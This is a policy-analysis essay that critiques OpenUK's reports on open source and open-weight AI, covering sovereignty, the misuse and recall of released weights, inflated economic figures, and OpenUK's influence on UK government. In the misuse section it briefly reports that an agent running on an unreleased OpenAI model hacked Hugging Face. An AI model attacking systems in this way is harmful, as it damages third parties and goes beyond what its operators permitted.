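Cheaper models do not necessarily give more people control over the technology. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* (2024) objects that talk of "open" AI often diverts attention from how concentrated the industry is. Barth now accepts much of this objection. In her conclusion to the July 2026 edition, she wrote that the model layer "remains highly concentrated" because only large companies can afford to train the biggest models, and that these companies develop them in private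 and publish the result. People who download a model can adapt it, but they have no say in how the company builds the next one.

OpenUK's second argument is that openness brings transparency, and that transparency brings trust. This is convincing for code and training data, which outsiders can inspect for errors and bias, but much less so for weights alone, which are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. OpenUK's own evidence also suggests that releasing weights does not ensure transparency. In the Stanford transparency index of December 2025, the average developer scored 41 out of 100, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, both known for open-weight models, scored 32 and 26.

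Sovereignty, by which OpenUK means a country's control over the technology it depends on, has become the most prominent argument. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. The government lifted most of the restrictions on 30 June. A British hospital or bank that had built a service on either model would have lost that service overnight, while one running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. The sovereignty argument seems to me the strongest in the series, and it doesn't depend on any of OpenUK's statistics.

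The protection covers only the version already on a user's own machine. Nobody can revoke that copy, but the company can stop releasing new models openly. Alibaba has kept its newest flagship, Qwen 3.7, behind a paid service, and Meta's recent models are closed. Barth warned that an open-weight release may be "a revocable corporate gift" without open data and lasting governance.

The argument from public benefit became prominent at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. OpenUK's *AI Action Summit Report* (2025) highlights two launches there. ROOST, which builds open source tools for AI safety, started with $30m. Current AI, a foundation that funds shared data and public-interest projects, started with $400m and hopes to reach $2.5bn within five years. Both are good examples of public benefit, partly because neither depends on releasing the weights of a powerful model. OpenUK then wrote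 three reports around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and Lwin says one purpose of OpenUK's sister body, OpenHQ, is to work with communities such as India's.

By July 2026 Brock was arguing that Britain should stop trying to build large models and concentrate on agents, developer tools and adapting other people's models. That is plausible for a country with less money than the US or China. But OpenUK's claim that the profits will come from this work is a forecast, since it concedes that there is limited evidence of financial return from either open or closed AI.

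### Misuse, and weights that nobody can recall

OpenUK wrote very little about misuse in the early editions. The 2023 report has a section called "Benefits and Risks of Openness in AI", but it contains only news of British policy. A contributor, Benedict Macon-Cooney of the Tony Blair Institute, warned that openness also gives "bad actors" powerful tools. He suggested offering cloud access to the most advanced models, so that people could use them without receiving the weights. The developer could then cut off anyone who abused the model, which it cannot do after releasing the weights.

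In 2024, OpenUK's "AI and Open Innovation" quoted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, in which OpenUK had called for nuanced rules for different kinds of openness and Getty Images had warned against exempting open models from obligations. That July, OpenUK argued in its "Open Manifesto" that more openness would make AI safer. Lawton (2024), in *OpenUK*, observed that this would mean confronting concerns about "enabling bad actors". In December, OpenUK's summary of an American government report on open models listed nine benefits and mentioned the need to monitor risks only in passing.

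One bullet point in the July 2026 edition's summary of older literature lists cyberattacks, misinformation and "bioengineering misuse" as dangers of releasing powerful models without safeguards. The remedies that follow include security scanning, safety benchmarks and lists of software components. These mostly help a company check that what it installs is safe, and do nothing to stop a person who downloads a model to misuse it.

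Elsewhere in the same edition, OpenUK repeats Mozilla's point that an open-weight model "cannot simply be switched off", and counts this as a strength. It is a strength for the hospital, but it also means that a developer cannot withdraw a released model after discovering that it can help people make weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recognises that open-weight models benefit researchers and businesses, especially those with fewer resources. It also warns that developers cannot recall these models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when people run a model outside any monitored environment.

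OpenUK has two counterarguments, though it made neither in response to Bengio's report. In 2023 it argued that governments should mainly regulate how people use AI rather than the tool itself. This works for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect and fine, but much less well for an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model.

The other reply is that openness helps defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on one of its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that defenders were at a disadvantage because they could not examine the closed model. His argument is reasonable, and the incident also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent harm. But the comparison with open source software has limits. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can publish a fix that most users will want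 to install, whereas an attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

OpenUK's research manager, Karan Saini, came closest to accepting this. Some AI companies restrict access to their best tools for finding security flaws, on the grounds that publication currently "arms attackers faster than it protects defenders". Saini judged that this reasoning "is not obviously wrong", and objected mainly that paying customers get protection first.

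The case for releasing a model's weights depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. If they are well behind, the release gives attackers little they didn't already have, and the benefits probably outweigh the risks. OpenUK celebrates Kimi K3 because it has nearly caught up with closed models. It also describes how Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Neither Brock's introduction nor Barth's conclusion connects these two points, but if open models soon match the abilities that Anthropic held back, its restrictions will have done little more than give defenders some time.

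Little research is available to settle how governments should respond. An evidence review commissioned by the UK government and published in September 2026, two months after OpenUK's latest AI edition, found gaps in the evidence on the governance of open-source AI. These gaps are a reason for caution about both restricting and releasing open models, but a restriction, unlike the release of a model's weights, can be reversed if it proves mistaken.

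## How have the reports been used to influence policy?

OpenUK wants the British government to promote open source as well as leave open models unrestricted. Since 2022 it has asked for open source skills in schools, more open source in public purchasing and a national foundation, and supported most of these requests with figures from State of Open. A House of Lords committee took up some of its arguments, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, has paid for its advice. There is much less evidence that the figures themselves changed any decision.

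### What OpenUK asked for

| Date | Request | OpenUK figures offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | A parliamentary group on open technology | None |
| July 2024 | Skills, public sector capacity, AI openness | 27% of tech sector GVA; GitHub accounts; AI repositories |
| November 2024 | Public procurement that gives open source a fair chance | "Up to £43.15 billion"; 27% of the digital economy |
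| March and July 2026 | A national foundation for open source | AI repositories |

OpenUK released its "Open Manifesto" report on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, with three requests for the next government. The first was to include open source in apprenticeships and the national curriculum, because contributing gives people a "living CV" and lets them work from home for employers abroad. The second was to build expertise in an existing central department and to require publicly funded projects to release their work openly wherever possible. The third was to "open up AI", with regulators recognising degrees of openness and safety work growing around tools such as Inspect, the AI Safety Institute's open source software for testing models.

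OpenUK used the 27% figure in its economic case for all three requests, but the figure supports none of them well. The share of revenue that firms attribute to open source cannot show whether Britain lacks skills, whether a department would save money or whether developers should release their models. The contributor counts do relate to skills, but they measure how many people contribute, not how many people employers need.

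The November 2024 report makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on what open source is worth to the country. In it, Mike Bracken, a former head of the Government Digital Service, wrote that a few suppliers dominate public sector technology, and asked the government to make open standards a condition of selling to it. Some officials believe they cannot ask for open source in a tender because procurement rules forbid naming a product. Iain Mitchell KC, a barrister, replied that open source is a kind of licence, not a product, so a buyer can require it if there is an objective justification. The rule on objective justification can also protect a closed system. In a 2011 case, NHS Scotland relied on it to insist that new radiotherapy machines run on its existing proprietary software, which worked with only one supplier's machines.

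OpenUK planned an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of MPs and peers, and offered to act as its secretariat, but the group seems never to have been set up. ITPro's *All-party parliamentary group for open technology announced* reported that OpenUK had launched the group, but OpenUK's *Proposed APPG in Open Tech* describes it as still "in set-up process" and subject to Parliament's approval.

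OpenUK's largest request is for a national foundation, which Brock proposed in *Making the UK the Home of Open Source* (March 2026). The foundation would hold code, standards and datasets that the UK had paid for, run training and events, and distribute public and private money to projects. It would replace both a government open source office and a sovereign fund, and would eventually support itself partly by taking a percentage of revenue from businesses it had helped. OpenUK also wants 20% of public innovation spending reserved for maintenance and the wider open source ecosystem, but doesn't explain why 20% is the right share.

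Brock repeated the call in July, and Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* compared the proposed foundation to the American one, which houses many of the world's largest open source projects. OpenUK's main example of what Britain loses is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Two engineers in London created MCP for Anthropic, which later gave it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Open Source For You's *OpenUK Urges UK Govt To Build National Open Source Foundation* attributes that choice to the lack of a suitable British body, citing David Soria Parra, one of the two engineers.

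That supports OpenUK's case, but less than it appears to. The national foundation would hold work paid for by the UK, but Anthropic paid for MCP. Anthropic also needed its competitors to adopt the standard, and OpenAI put a project of its own into the foundation that received MCP. Anthropic might well have chosen an established American body even if the UK had had a national foundation.

The repository counts don't do much to show that Britain needs a new institution either. Germany has a state fund for open source, now a government agency. Britain has neither a fund nor a foundation, yet its count of popular AI repositories has grown more than twice as fast as Germany's. This doesn't show that the German fund failed, since its purpose isn't to produce popular AI projects. A list of British projects that moved abroad because they had no institution to host them at home, with an estimate of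 the jobs or revenue that went with them, would be far more useful evidence.

### Who has cited the figures

The 27% figure was originally the average share of revenue that firms in the 2023 survey got from open source. ITPro's *UK open source ecosystem can bridge growing tech industry skills gap*, an article on "Skills or Bust", credited 27% of the tech sector's GVA to the "UK-based individuals" in the global open source workforce. OpenUK's *Written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) to the House of Lords credited the 27% to open source "businesses and individuals". By July 2024, OpenUK said that British individuals and businesses had "demonstrably generated" it. In November, OpenUK described the figure as 27% of the UK's "Digital economy" and "undoubtedly growing", though OpenUK had published no new estimate.

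The people who write open source software are often not the people who earn money from it. A British firm that sells support for code written in California counts towards the 27%, but a developer in Leeds whose American employer pays her to work on Linux does not. If British contributors had produced the whole £13.59bn, each of the 31,800 who had ever had a contribution accepted would have produced about £427,000 in a single year.

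The switch to "Digital economy" also inflates the figure. Elsewhere in the November report, Mitchell puts the tech sector at 7.2% of the UK's GVA, or roughly £160bn, which is about three times the size of the industry OpenUK had used. Taking 27% of that would give about £43bn.

The £43.15bn figure from 2021 was still in use three years later, when Mitchell kept the words "up to" but left out the lower bound of £10.5bn and suggested that the true value was "significantly higher". He reasoned that the European Commission had removed 230,000 developers from its EU total because of Brexit, so Britain probably had nearer 200,000 than 126,000. This made an error in OpenUK's original estimate worse. OpenUK had mixed up the counts of accounts and contributors, and 230,000 is the difference between the two. Putting 200,000 into OpenUK's formula would give about £68bn.

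OpenUK's 2023 report lists McKinsey and GitHub as users of its work. GitHub, as a sponsor and data supplier, is hardly an outside user.

The Lords inquiry into large language models is a better test of influence, because OpenUK's submission and the committee's use of it are both public. The submission began with the 27% figure and a count of 3.2 million GitHub accounts, which OpenUK called "the standard method" of measuring open source developers. The committee's February 2024 report cited OpenUK's evidence in at least six footnotes in its chapter on open and closed models. All six concern arguments, such as that open models are cheaper and that large companies may capture regulators (House of Lords, 2024). The committee used a government study for the size of the British AI industry.

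The committee concluded that the government should make competition an explicit policy objective, avoid favouring either open or closed models, and avoid stifling low-risk open ones. These conclusions were broadly favourable to OpenUK, which had asked for rules that distinguish between kinds of openness. But the wording about competition is closest to the oral evidence of Ben Brooks, then at the AI company Stability AI, who had asked for "open innovation and competition" to be an explicit objective. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, spoke at OpenUK's conference the following week. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* (2024) reports that she told the government not to take sides.

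OpenUK has kept up this kind of access, launching its July 2025 report at a House of Commons reception, as Bridgwater reported. Access lets OpenUK make its case, but doesn't show that it has persuaded anyone. In its Lords evidence, for example, OpenUK asked the government to confirm that AI developers could train on publicly available British data, but in July 2026 it still described that copyright question as unresolved, with "yet more consultation" to come.

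### What government has done

UKRI's contracts with OpenUK are the clearest link between OpenUK and public policy. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of public contracts, shows that UKRI awarded OpenUK £49,999 in January 2024, without a competition, to analyse data on grant recipients and identify future requirements. A second notice on Contracts Finder covers a £49,800 contract titled "Open Tech Office UKRI", which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. UKRI invited a group of suppliers to quote for this contract but did not hold an open tender.

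The second contract probably produced the recommendations that OpenUK published in March 2026. OpenUK said it had brought them to UKRI a year earlier, and it is now turning them into detailed programmes in a second phase. BetaNews' *OpenUK and UKRI collaborate on sustainable open source software* describes the joint work as guidance on how public bodies should create, release and maintain open source software.

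Neither notice mentions State of Open in its description of the work. OpenUK cites more than five years of "researching and reporting" as a qualification, and the reports plausibly helped it win the contracts by making it look like the obvious expert. That would be real influence, but through OpenUK's reputation rather than any particular number. As far as OpenUK's account shows, UKRI has not adopted the foundation either. In March, OpenUK planned to seek support from other departments next.

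The reports' link to the government's June 2026 support for open source AI is much weaker. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, announced a fund offering more than £500,000 worth of computing power to the strongest projects from a hackathon, according to the UK government's *New backing for open source AI builders*. His department had held the hackathon with NVIDIA, the chip company, the weekend before. ITPro reported that he also created a board of ten developers under 30 to advise the government directly.

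*Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) describes the policy in terms close to the title of OpenUK's March paper, but OpenUK appears to have taken that wording from the minister, Narayan. The March paper attributes the phrase "home of open source AI" to Narayan, who had used it a couple of weeks earlier. The package also doesn't closely match OpenUK's requests. It contains computing time and a small advisory board, while OpenUK had asked for a permanent institution, skills and changes to procurement.

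The government is spending far more on hardware than on the computing fund for open source developers. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1bn plan, about 2,000 times the size of the fund, with £750m for a national supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. This may be the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, since RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) gives matching sums for it.

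The £1.1bn plan is connected to OpenUK's reports only by its timing and the shared theme of sovereignty. SC Media UK attributes the plan to geopolitical tension and says it followed a warning from MPs that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media that open-weight models can give businesses considerable control, but that Britain remains dependent if foreign companies own the most capable models. This is a serious objection to Brock's advice that Britain stop trying to build large models.

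Concern about sovereignty would probably have pushed the government in this direction even without OpenUK, as American limits on chip exports were already an issue. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models cannot explain the June announcements, because the restrictions came on 12 June, two days after Narayan's speech.

Technology companies are another plausible cause. NVIDIA sells the chips that most AI developers use, so it benefits when more people build with open models. Meta gave $1m to the Alan Turing Institute for a fellowship that places engineers in government to build open source AI tools, using models such as Llama, according to the UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*. This doesn't prove that either company lobbied, but both had a direct role in government programmes. OpenUK had also worked with Meta on Llama 2, which makes it harder to separate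 OpenUK's influence from Meta's.

### Who speaks for open source?

The Lords committee warned in 2024 that officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on "a narrow pool of private sector expertise". It recommended stronger safeguards, including outside challenge, when the government's technology department and regulators commission advice. The warning was general, but OpenUK is an example of the problem because it takes money from Google and Microsoft, publishes research in favour of open source and then advises a public funder on it.

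Brock has made a similar complaint about others. In the March 2026 paper she wrote that companies "sponsor reporting" and win the attention of policymakers, and that much recent research on open source deserves "a pinch of salt". She said one think tank had twice withdrawn invitations to her because her views did not suit its funders. She defends OpenUK by saying that it takes general funding from several companies, not money for a particular project, and that only its research team and advisers direct its reports.

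The Lords inquiry provides some evidence for that defence, since OpenUK did not simply repeat the position of two of its sponsors, Google and Microsoft. They told the committee that powerful open models were risky enough to need more safeguards. OpenUK said that the risks of opening models were "largely the same as for closed systems" and that a limited amount of AI-specific regulation would be adequate.

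Several funders can still share an interest in wider use of open source, and the defence does not cover OpenUK's own interest in the foundation. OpenUK has not said who would run it, but Brock writes that "those who understand" open source should lead, and that the UK has many of them. OpenUK would be an obvious candidate. It is also working on the design, and has advised against two of the main alternatives, a government open source office and a sovereign fund. Before funding a foundation, the government should get a second opinion from people who would not expect to run it.
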